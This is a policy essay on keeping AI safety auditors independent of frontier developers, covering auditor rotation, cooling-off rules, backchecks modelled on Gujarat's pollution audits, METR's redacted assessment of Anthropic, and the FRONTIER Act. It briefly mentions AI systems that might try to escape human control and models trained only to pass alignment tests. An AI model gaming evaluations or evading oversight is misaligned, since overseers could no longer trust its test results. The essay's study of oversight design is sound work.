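Rotation rules limit how long an individual auditor can build a relationship with one company. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must leave the client's audit after five years and stay off it for another five. Other partners with a significant role may serve for seven years and must then stay off for two. The accounting firm can stay, so it still has a financial reason to keep the client happy, and the new partner may be a close colleague of the old one.

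Rotation is easy to check because it depends only on dates, but some bank regulators have been slow to apply it to all the relevant staff. The FDIC rotated the examiners in charge of large banks but not the case managers who supervised those banks, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. The Federal Reserve and another bank regulator had policies to rotate comparable staff every five years. GAO recommended that the FDIC rotate its case managers too, to limit close relationships with bank managers.

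Evidence from accounting does not clearly support rotating audit partners. *Does increased Audit Partner Tenure reduce Audit Quality?* found no significant link between a partner's years with a large client and that client's accruals. With small clients, long-serving partners seemed to become less willing to accept aggressive accounting, perhaps because they knew the business better. *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (2025) examined 25,756 yearly observations of companies in Australia and found that 17% involved mandatory rotation and 55% a voluntary change of partner before the five-year limit. The legal limit may therefore matter less often than it appears to, unless firms make early changes because of it.

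Rotation takes up more of an inspector's time when companies are hard to understand. If an AI inspector needs six months to learn how a developer works, she spends 10% of a five-year assignment learning, but 25% of a two-year one. Rotation also does little to reduce her hopes of an industry job, because every developer she moves to could hire her, and each move gives her more to offer the next.

The SEC exempts accounting firms with fewer than five public-company clients and fewer than ten partners from partner rotation, provided that the PCAOB reviews each audit concerned at least once every three years. A similar exemption might suit AI auditing, since many AI evaluators are also small. Review by a capable outside body could let them keep an experienced lead who would otherwise have to leave soon after learning what to look for.

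### The cost in expertise

In the long run, restrictions may put people off joining an overseer at all. Kalmenovitz and colleagues tried to estimate this with a model based on their payroll data. They calculated that removing the one-year ban would increase recruitment by only 0.1% and leniency by 1.3%. An earlier version, summarised in Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), put the increase in leniency at almost 3% and predicted that doubling the restrictions would reduce the supply of staff by just 0.14%. These figures are rough, as the estimate for leniency more than halved within about three months.

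They may also be a poor guide to AI. The model covers the federal workforce as a whole and a ban that leaves officials free to take industry jobs. An AI researcher gives up far more pay by joining government, and a rule that kept her out of every frontier developer for two years would leave her few places to use her skills. Bond and Glode's model also suggests that such a rule would deter recruits, because the chance of leaving for industry is part of what attracts people to regulation.

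Restrictions on hiring from industry could also exclude some of the strictest regulators. In *Navigating the Revolving Door*, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025) traced the careers of senior federal regulators from college onwards. Those who had moved between government and the private sector handled more complex rules than their peers and enforced rules more strictly. Agencies may simply give their most capable people the hardest work, so the moves may not have caused the difference. But an agency that excluded these people would still lose their ability.

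Because AI develops quickly, a ban before joining is especially wasteful of expertise. If a recruit's knowledge of how a developer works stays useful for three years, a one-year wait wastes a third of it and a two-year wait wastes two-thirds. The same speed makes a ban after leaving more effective, because what a former inspector knows about test plans also goes out of date, and even one year may protect most of it. This suggests short restrictions before joining, limited to the recruit's old employer, and firmer ones after leaving.

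An overseer could reduce the burden by paying departing inspectors while they wait. A GS-14 engineer earns up to about $190,000 a year. If ten left CAISI in a year, paying them for a year each could take almost a fifth of its $10 million allocation, so the centre would need extra money.

Brundage and colleagues support cooling-off periods in both directions but recognise that a long one might leave too few qualified people. They propose an exception that would let recent employees of AI companies work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task while someone else leads the audit. For example, a recent employee could check whether a developer's testers tried hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability. The lead auditor would choose the scope, weigh the result against other evidence and write the conclusions. The audit report would have to justify the exception and disclose it prominently.

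This compromise is sensible when another expert can check the work. It is less convincing when the recent employee is the only person on the team who understands the result, because the lead auditor may have to accept the employee's opinion. Brundage and colleagues consider a related danger, that the lead might be a mere "front" for a subcontractor who does all the work. They reply that this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rules, and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives the lead a reason to ask harder questions, but she still needs the knowledge to judge the answers, so at least one other technical expert without recent ties to the company should be able to follow the work.

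### Independence from politicians

An overseer with no staff from industry can still depend on someone else. The White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI, reportedly over his past at Anthropic. Neither of his successors, Chris Fall and Arvind Raman, came from an AI developer. Raman, the acting director since Fall resigned, was an engineering dean at Purdue University before he became head of NIST.

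This did not make the centre more independent of the White House. The Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials to help manage it, the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross. Under the plan Reuters described in October, the three senior staff moving to the White House would report to them.

Two former government officials told the Associated Press anonymously that others at the centre now report informally to a White House office. ABC News carried the AP's article in November, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Nobody has shown that the arrangement changed a test result. But it gives political appointees a chance to influence the centre's findings, and outsiders would struggle to notice while its reports stay unpublished. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in publication in August.

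AI companies could still benefit from influence through politicians, since a developer with no former employees at the centre can take its complaint to the White House. But companies don't always want a weak tester. For example, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

The vacancies themselves also do harm. When Fall resigned, the Commerce Department told Axios that it expected to name a new director in the coming weeks, and a department official said his appointment had always been temporary. By November it had not named one, and the centre had lost other staff. Raman also has to run the rest of NIST. Looser hiring rules might make the post easier to fill, but they wouldn't protect a new director from a change of attitude in the White House. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish test results would give more protection against that than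 another cooling-off period.

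## Audit procedures that do not rely on the auditor's loyalty

Personnel rules try to make an auditor less attached to the company she audits. An overseer can instead change what she gains or loses by telling the truth, whatever her attachments. The best evidence that this can work comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The state already had personnel rules: auditors needed technical degrees, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the cost of taking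 the measurements properly, so some auditors evidently did not take them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year test of a different system, which they ran with the state's pollution regulator on 473 factories. They chose about half of the factories at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
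- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges, which could not audit these factories themselves, made unannounced backchecks of a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

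The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges backchecked some of them too, without warning their auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles. In the backchecks, 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

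Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance for a factory in the new system. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. A smaller comparison of each firm's readings with backchecks found a difference in the same direction, but it could be due to chance.

Factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A few extreme readings account for part of this, and capping them reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within legal limits barely changed, probably because the regulator was much tougher on extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution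 was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave most factories little new reason to cut pollution, and an honest audit of an AI developer may also change little if no official will act on it.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the new system contributed, because every factory in it got all the parts together. Dividing 473 factories among several versions would have left too few in each. Accuracy pay may have helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Backchecks may have helped too, since auditors under the old system became more accurate after a surprise one, but the researchers describe this evidence as tentative.

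The parts probably also depend on each other. An assigned auditor who faced no backchecks could still take a bribe or keep the fee without measuring anything. If companies chose their own auditors, those known for leniency would still win clients, even with backchecks. An AI overseer that copied only the cheapest part could not expect the same results.

### Assignment and pooled fees

A government agency could assign auditors to frontier developers by keeping a list of qualified firms, removing those with a conflict of interest, and drawing one at random. The developer could not dismiss the auditor for a harsh report or look for a more lenient one. The agency could instead choose the auditor itself, which would let it match skills to the job, but a random draw would protect the developer from an administration that wanted to send a hostile auditor to a company it disliked.

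The draw works less well when the list is short. If eight firms qualify but five have recent ties to the developer, the developer can guess that one of the other three will be chosen and can try to please all of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work, as it would at an AI company. Longer assignments involve the same trade-off as rotation.

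Pooled fees would replace the auditee-pays model. Each developer would pay a levy, perhaps in proportion to its revenue so that smaller companies can afford it, and the agency would pay auditors a fee that it sets before the audit begins. The fee has to cover the real cost of the work, as Gujarat's old system shows. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to auditee-pays "urgently explored", along with standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

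Other sources of money have drawbacks too. A government could fund audits from taxes, but it could also cut the budget of an auditor whose findings embarrassed it. Donors can support a nonprofit auditor, but they may have their own views about AI or stakes in AI companies. Insurers and investors could pay for audits, but they mainly want to know about risks that could cost them money. A pooled levy makes the auditor less dependent on any one payer, but a developer could still buy other services from the auditor or offer jobs to the auditor's staff.

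### Backchecks and the size of the penalty

In a backcheck of an AI audit, a second team would take a sample of the first auditor's findings and repeat the work from the original evidence, without seeing her conclusions. The sample has to include items she cleared, because a breach she hid would be recorded as cleared. The developer would also have to store the exact version of the model she tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so a backcheck of the current version might produce different results even if the first auditor was honest.

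The threat of a backcheck deters lying only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose an auditor's silence about a breach is worth $2 million to her, as in the earlier example of the collusion condition. A second team backchecks one report in five and always detects a hidden breach. If she keeps the $2 million even after detection, a penalty F removes the temptation when

0.2 × F ≥ $2 million,

so it must be at least $10 million. If backchecks detect only half of hidden breaches, the minimum doubles to $20 million.

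Few auditors could pay that. Losing her career might cost an auditor a few million dollars, and the audit firm could pay some of the rest, which would give it a reason to supervise her. But it is more practical to backcheck the most important findings more often. If a second team repeated every test that decides whether a model can launch, and always detected a hidden failure, a penalty of $2 million would be enough. With only five or six frontier developers, backchecking one audit in five would mean checking about one a year, so it would be better to backcheck part of every audit, as the colleges did by sampling individual readings.

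Large penalties should require clear evidence of concealment, because honest AI testers may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, whereas two chemists who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that much of this work is ready for auditing. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make standardised claims that anyone could verify. If she is right, backchecks can for now verify only some parts of an audit, such as whether a promised test took place and whether its reported score was correct. When teams disagree about the other parts, the disagreement is useful information about uncertainty, but it is a poor reason to punish anyone.

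A backcheck can also find an honest auditor's blind spots, but only if the second team doesn't share them.

### Surprise inspections and withheld tests

Under both systems in Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance and only the backchecks were unannounced, so a factory could run its pollution controls on the day of the audit. An AI company could similarly assign its best engineers to monitoring during the week of an audit. An auditor with standing access could ask without notice for the records of a randomly chosen launch, or compare the model customers are using with the one the company submitted for testing. The choice of launch has to stay secret until the auditor asks for the records, as the KPMG case showed.

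Surprise inspections are difficult at a company that guards valuable secrets, because security staff can't let a stranger into sensitive systems on demand and would need to approve the auditors beforehand. Keeping auditors on site permanently makes surprise inspections easier, but the auditors also become familiar colleagues, which may make them reluctant to report harsh findings.

Withheld tests stop a company from preparing its model for particular questions. The auditor would write them herself, reveal only the general subject, and replace them after use. But the model usually runs on the company's computers, which can record every question. The auditor could run it on hardware she controls, but the company would then have to trust her with a copy of the model, one of its most valuable secrets. A cheaper approach is to treat every question as public once the company's computers have processed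 it, though this still adds to the expense of testing because experts have to keep writing new questions.

Even secret questions don't guarantee a fair result. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests. New questions of a familiar kind might not reveal this, so an auditor needs to vary the type of test as well as the wording.

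### Separate teams and simultaneous reports

If different people plan an audit and judge its results, an overseer can use a former employee's knowledge of the company without letting her decide the outcome. She could help the planners choose which records to request and which safeguards to attack. The planners would then write down the tests and pass marks before anyone sees a result. A second team, with no ties to the company, would decide whether it had passed.

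She could still protect her old colleagues by steering the plan away from a weak spot, so at least one planner should come from elsewhere. The plan also has to leave room for changes, because a good audit team follows up unexpected discoveries. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust an audit's scope as problems emerge. If the team recorded each change and the reason for it, a backchecker could see whether the changes consistently favoured the company.

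Sending the report to the regulator and the company at the same time prevents the company from negotiating over a draft that officials have never seen. This step does little on its own. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors already had to submit their reports to both the factory and the regulator, and many of those reports were false when they were submitted. The company also needs a chance to correct mistakes in the report. It could send written comments to both the auditor and the regulator, so that officials could see what changes it requested.

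### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. It wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR had been working at Anthropic since August to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said a speedup of around 1.3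 or 3 times would not surprise it.

The public can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but it could not show readers what they covered. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa also reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

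Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. Someone worried about the speed of AI development might accept that reason, but a company could also give it for hiding embarrassing evidence, and outsiders can't tell why Anthropic redacted a particular detail.

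Before the results came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too close to the company and had too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

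METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that these ties have not made it a mouthpiece for the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa reports that the public version of Anthropic's risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In May, METR (2026) had said that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

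Gyges's point about authority is stronger. METR says its funding comes from donations, but it depends on companies for access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. METR wrote that it offered this option and challenged relatively few redactions because it needed good working relationships with the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. A pooled fee would not remove this pressure, because the companies' leverage over METR comes from access rather than money.

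A legal right to information would help more. If Anthropic had to give a regulator the unredacted assessment and a list of the requests it had refused, officials could judge whether the secrecy was reasonable without helping any competitor. Anthropic could also voluntarily arrange something like a backcheck by showing the same evidence to SecureBio or Accenture, two other evaluators it already works with, and asking for a separate estimate before METR's is known. Agreement between the two estimates would reassure the public more than METR's alone, although Anthropic would still have chosen both evaluators and the evidence.

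### Assurance levels and an overseer of auditors

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company tells her and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, she assumes less and examines the whole organisation.

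AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. The leading companies should soon reach AAL-2, where auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine its risks more broadly. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. METR's work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as deep access to private data, but it answered a narrow question and the company could refuse requests.

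These levels describe how hard it would be for a company to deceive its auditor, but they don't directly measure whether the auditor might deceive the public. An auditor with a job offer from the company and access to all its records could write a misleading report that appears to deserve a high level.

For this reason Brundage and colleagues also recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the nonprofit that inspects accounting firms. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could check whether AI auditors followed their plans, kept their evidence and disclosed their ties. It could also run the backchecks. These would go further than reviewing an auditor's files, which can look complete even if she has misreported a test.

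An overseer of auditors would not by itself end the auditee-pays model. Duflo and colleagues point out that American accounting firms came under outside oversight in 2002, but the companies they audit still hire them. In every audit market they knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. The new body would also need AI experts and might hire them from the auditors it inspects, which would create a revolving door between the two. But it would have fewer posts to fill than the audit firms, so it could be stricter about who fills them.

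### Access for public-interest groups

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who also worked on the nursing-home study, proposed another check in their 1991 article *Tripartism*. They argued that regulators often get better results by cooperating with companies than by punishing every fault, but that the long relationships and discretion that make cooperation possible also make capture easier. Rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion reduces the risk of capture but also weakens cooperation.

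"Tripartism: Regulatory Capture and Empowerment" (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) proposes adding a public-interest group as a third party. The group would receive all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to take the company to court. A company that had won over the regulator would have to win over the group as well. Because the group might also be captured, rival groups should be able to compete for its role.

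In AI oversight, a consumer or civil liberties group could appoint an expert to read the unredacted audit under a confidentiality agreement. The expert could tell the public whether the published summary was fair, without revealing the details. She could also have the right to demand backchecks. If these requests raised the share of reports backchecked from one in five to two in five, the minimum penalty in the earlier example would fall from $10 million to $5 million.

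Every additional reader could leak a dangerous or valuable secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict agreement, and the same arrangement could cover the group's expert. Finding that expert is a harder problem, because few such groups employ anyone who could spot a missing test, and they would have to recruit from the same small pool as everyone else. A group might also oppose a company regardless of the evidence, which could make the company less willing to discuss problems openly. Ayres and Braithwaite thought some forms of capture could be desirable.

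### One audit from start to finish

In a hypothetical audit, the developer has promised in its safety framework to test every model for biological weapons risks before launch. A model fails the test if it helps with more than 5% of dangerous requests.

The agency draws an audit firm at random and pays it from the pool. One member of the firm's team designed safety tests at the developer until 18 months ago. She has sold her stock in the developer and served a cooling-off period, and the firm discloses her history. She helps plan the audit but does not lead it.

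She tells the other planners that the product team often adjusts a model after the safety team has tested it. They decide to compare the tested and released versions for three of the past year's 12 launches. A planner who never worked for an AI company adds questions in languages that the developer's test leaves out. The planners write down their methods, using the developer's own 5% limit, and give the agency a copy. The agency picks the three launches at random only after it has that copy. If the developer altered the model after testing in four of the 12 launches, the sample has about a 75% chance of including at least one of them.

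The auditors ask for the records without notice and find that one released model differs from the version that was tested. The former employee thinks the change was harmless, and her old colleagues agree. She may well be right, but a separate team of judges decides, and they have the released model tested with questions the developer has never seen. The model helps with 7% of the dangerous requests, so the judges record a failure.

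The agency and the developer receive the report on the same day. The developer has ten working days to point out factual errors, and sends its comments to both the auditors and the agency. It argues that some of the questions were harmless. The judges agree about a few and recalculate the result as 6.4%, which is still a failure. The agency can see exactly what changed. A second team then repeats the test on the stored model and examines one of the launches that the first team cleared.

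The auditors found the breach because of what she knew, and she could not suppress it by calling it harmless. But suppose she also knew that the safety team kept its failed results in a separate folder, and didn't tell the auditors. They would not know to ask for the folder, and a backcheck that followed the same plan would miss it too. A second team with its own plan might find it, or an auditor might find it by interviewing junior staff without their managers present.

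## What AI audit laws and bills do about auditor independence

As of December 2026, no American law in force required frontier developers to undergo independent safety audits. Illinois will require one from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require two kinds of audit nationwide. The European Commission can already send its own experts to evaluate a model. The Illinois law and the bill in Congress would both let developers choose their auditors, as factories did under Gujarat's old pollution audit system.

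### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other sponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act, a longer draft from June.

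In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Even if the committee approves it, the bill may not advance quickly. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors may have to reintroduce theirs.

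OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the bill in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessments.

The bill sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" frontier developer, which has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI, would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" one, which has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, would also have to retain an IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. This addresses a weakness of ordinary compliance audits, which a company can pass by promising very little.

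### The compliance auditor

The bill's strictest independence rules apply to the compliance auditor. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie any payment to the audit's results. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

However, the bill doesn't define "financial interest". The term clearly covers shares in the developer owned by the audit firm, but it might not cover an employee's shares or a consulting contract worth more than the audit. American accounting rules explicitly cover shares owned by anyone on the audit team or their immediate families.

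The rule on pay would prevent a bonus for a clean report, but a developer could still decide not to rehire a strict auditor. Suppose an auditor earns a flat $5 million a year and expects to keep the client for five years. After a harsh first report, it could lose the remaining four years of fees, or $20 million, even though no payment formally depends on the result.

Compliance auditors would not need a licence, and the bill assigns nobody to inspect their work. Their reports would go first to the developer, which would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the same version to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the system. A separate clause requires developers to give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact before publishing. If that clause covers audit reports, as it seems to, the government would eventually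 see the full text.

### The licensed verifier

An IVO would need a licence from the Under Secretary, who must first find that it has shown its independence from the AI industry. The FRONTIER Act leaves the definition of independence to regulations that the Under Secretary must issue within 180 days. These must cover conflicts of interest and funding sources, and include "self-audit requirements" for an IVO's staff and leaders, which means each IVO would check its own people's ties.

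Sections 3 to 7, which cover both kinds of audit, set no cooling-off period. Unless the regulations forbade it, a researcher could leave a developer and immediately start assessing it for an IVO. The ban on pay that depends on results also applies only to compliance auditors, so the statutory rules are stricter for them even though their job is narrower.

A reasonable argument for leaving details to regulation is that regulations are easier to change than laws. If Congress wrote a two-year cooling-off period into the law and it excluded nearly every qualified person, only another act of Congress could change it. But the Under Secretary would have to settle the rules in six months, after a public comment period in which developers could take part, and a successor could loosen them later.

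Subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the IVO that hires them. Brundage and colleagues would make an exception for recent industry employees who do narrow technical tasks under someone else's lead, but under this rule an IVO could use that exception only if the regulations allowed it.

The standard IVOs would apply leaves a lot to their judgement. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. An IVO might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a biological attack. Honest experts could disagree widely about that, so it would be hard to tell whether a favorable judgement came from leniency or optimism.

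Several provisions resemble the audit procedures that make an auditor's loyalty less important. IVOs must send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether that is enough.

IVOs would also have a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to describe any significant limits on that access. A developer that refused access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. An evaluator in METR's position would no longer depend on a company's goodwill for access, and the government could read whatever the company removed from the public version.

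The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", which comes close to a backcheck. But the bill sets no minimum number of extra assessments and doesn't require a different IVO to do them. An IVO that repeated its own assessment would be unlikely to expose its own dishonesty or blind spots.

The regulations must also list the grounds on which an IVO would lose its licence. One is a change that compromises its independence. Another is that a model it verified turns out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to report problems, but it may also produce defensive reports, since an IVO that lists 150 possible weaknesses can always say it gave a warning.

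Much would depend on the Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint without a fixed term. The bill also provides for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences, but does not require their members to be independent. If developers' employees filled those panels, the industry would help choose its own verifiers.

The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence. It could recommend changes but not make them. The first report would be due a year after the bill becomes law, which is probably too early to be very informative, because the largest developers would have up to a year from the first suitable licence to retain an IVO. If the Under Secretary issued that licence nine months after enactment, the report would be due nine months before the developers'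 deadline.

### Immunity from lawsuits

The FRONTIER Act would make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused through "willful misconduct". The bill takes its definition of that term from a law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines and drugs. A plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require, and could not demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

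The exception doesn't cover property damage. If a model crashed a bank's computers and caused $5 billion of damage without injuring anyone, nobody could sue the IVO for the loss, even if the IVO had lied about the model.

Immunity weakens the deterrent against false reports. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its daily fines apply only to developers. A dishonest IVO could, however, lose its licence, and the general law against lying to the government would presumably still apply.

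The case for immunity is that one catastrophe could produce claims many times larger than a small evaluator could pay or insure against. Without immunity, the best nonprofits might refuse to become IVOs. Credit-rating agencies reacted similarly in 2010, when Congress made it easier to sue them over ratings printed in bond prospectuses. They refused to let companies print their ratings. SEC rules required the prospectuses for many asset-backed bonds to include ratings, so sales of those bonds nearly stopped until the SEC waived the requirement.

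Some protection may therefore be necessary, but it doesn't have to be this broad. Capping damages for honest mistakes would address the fear of bankruptcy and still let victims sue a verifier that lied. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* covers the rest of the verification system in some detail but doesn't mention the immunity.

### What changed after the June draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the discussion draft from June, defined a single kind of auditor, a licensed IVO, that would both check whether a developer complied with the law and judge whether its safeguards were adequate. The July bill splits these jobs and requires a licence only for judging adequacy. As a result, a developer with $3 billion in revenue over three years would face only a compliance auditor, who would not need a licence.

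The split also has an advantage, because licensing both kinds of audit might have created a shortage. Many more firms could do a compliance audit than could judge whether a model might cause a catastrophe. But the bill doesn't stop a developer from hiring the same firm for both jobs, which would make that client worth more to the firm.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have blocked state laws for three years and that one safety group thought the plan did too little. The FRONTIER Act would stop states, with no end date, from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws. States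 also could not add stricter rules, such as a cooling-off period for auditors or a random draw to select them.

### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois is the only state with a law requiring outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in early July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

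Illinois's audit clause matches the federal bill's compliance audit almost word for word, including the bans on financial interests and on pay that depends on results. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, regardless of how much they spend on AI. The audit is somewhat broader than the federal one because it covers the developer's public reports on new models and whether its statements about risk are true, as well as its framework. Illinois doesn't license auditors or require anyone to judge whether a framework is adequate.

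The state would also know less than the federal government about what an audit found. The developer receives the report first and may remove trade secrets and other sensitive material before passing it on. Even if state officials request the report, they receive a redacted version under the law. A developer could hide an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret, and officials could judge that claim only by the developer's written justification.

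Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one template. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual audit as the main way Illinois goes further. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. Developers must explain how they use outside evaluators, but neither law requires them to hire an independent auditor. California's legislature passed an audit requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

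Illinois will let developers follow a federal law instead of the state one if the federal law requires at least roughly equivalent audits. Developers would then not have to undergo two nearly identical audits, even if Congress never blocked the state law.

### The European Union

The AI Act comes closest to taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These experts may come from the AI Office's scientific panel, whose members must publicly declare their interests.

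The scientific panel can also send the Commission a formal alert about a model it thinks poses a serious risk, and the alert can lead to an evaluation. This gives people outside both the companies and the Commission a way to start an inquiry. But evaluations aren't routine, and a developer could go for years without one. The Commission may order one when a company's documents don't show whether it complies, or to investigate risks across the EU market.

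Under the voluntary code of practice, developers are mostly responsible for routine evaluations. The code requires independent assessments in some situations, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, but the developer appoints the evaluator. The code also exempts models that are as safe as one already assessed, and developers that have looked for a suitable evaluator and found none. Tech Policy Press also warns that many evaluators are small organisations that can easily come to depend on the companies they assess.

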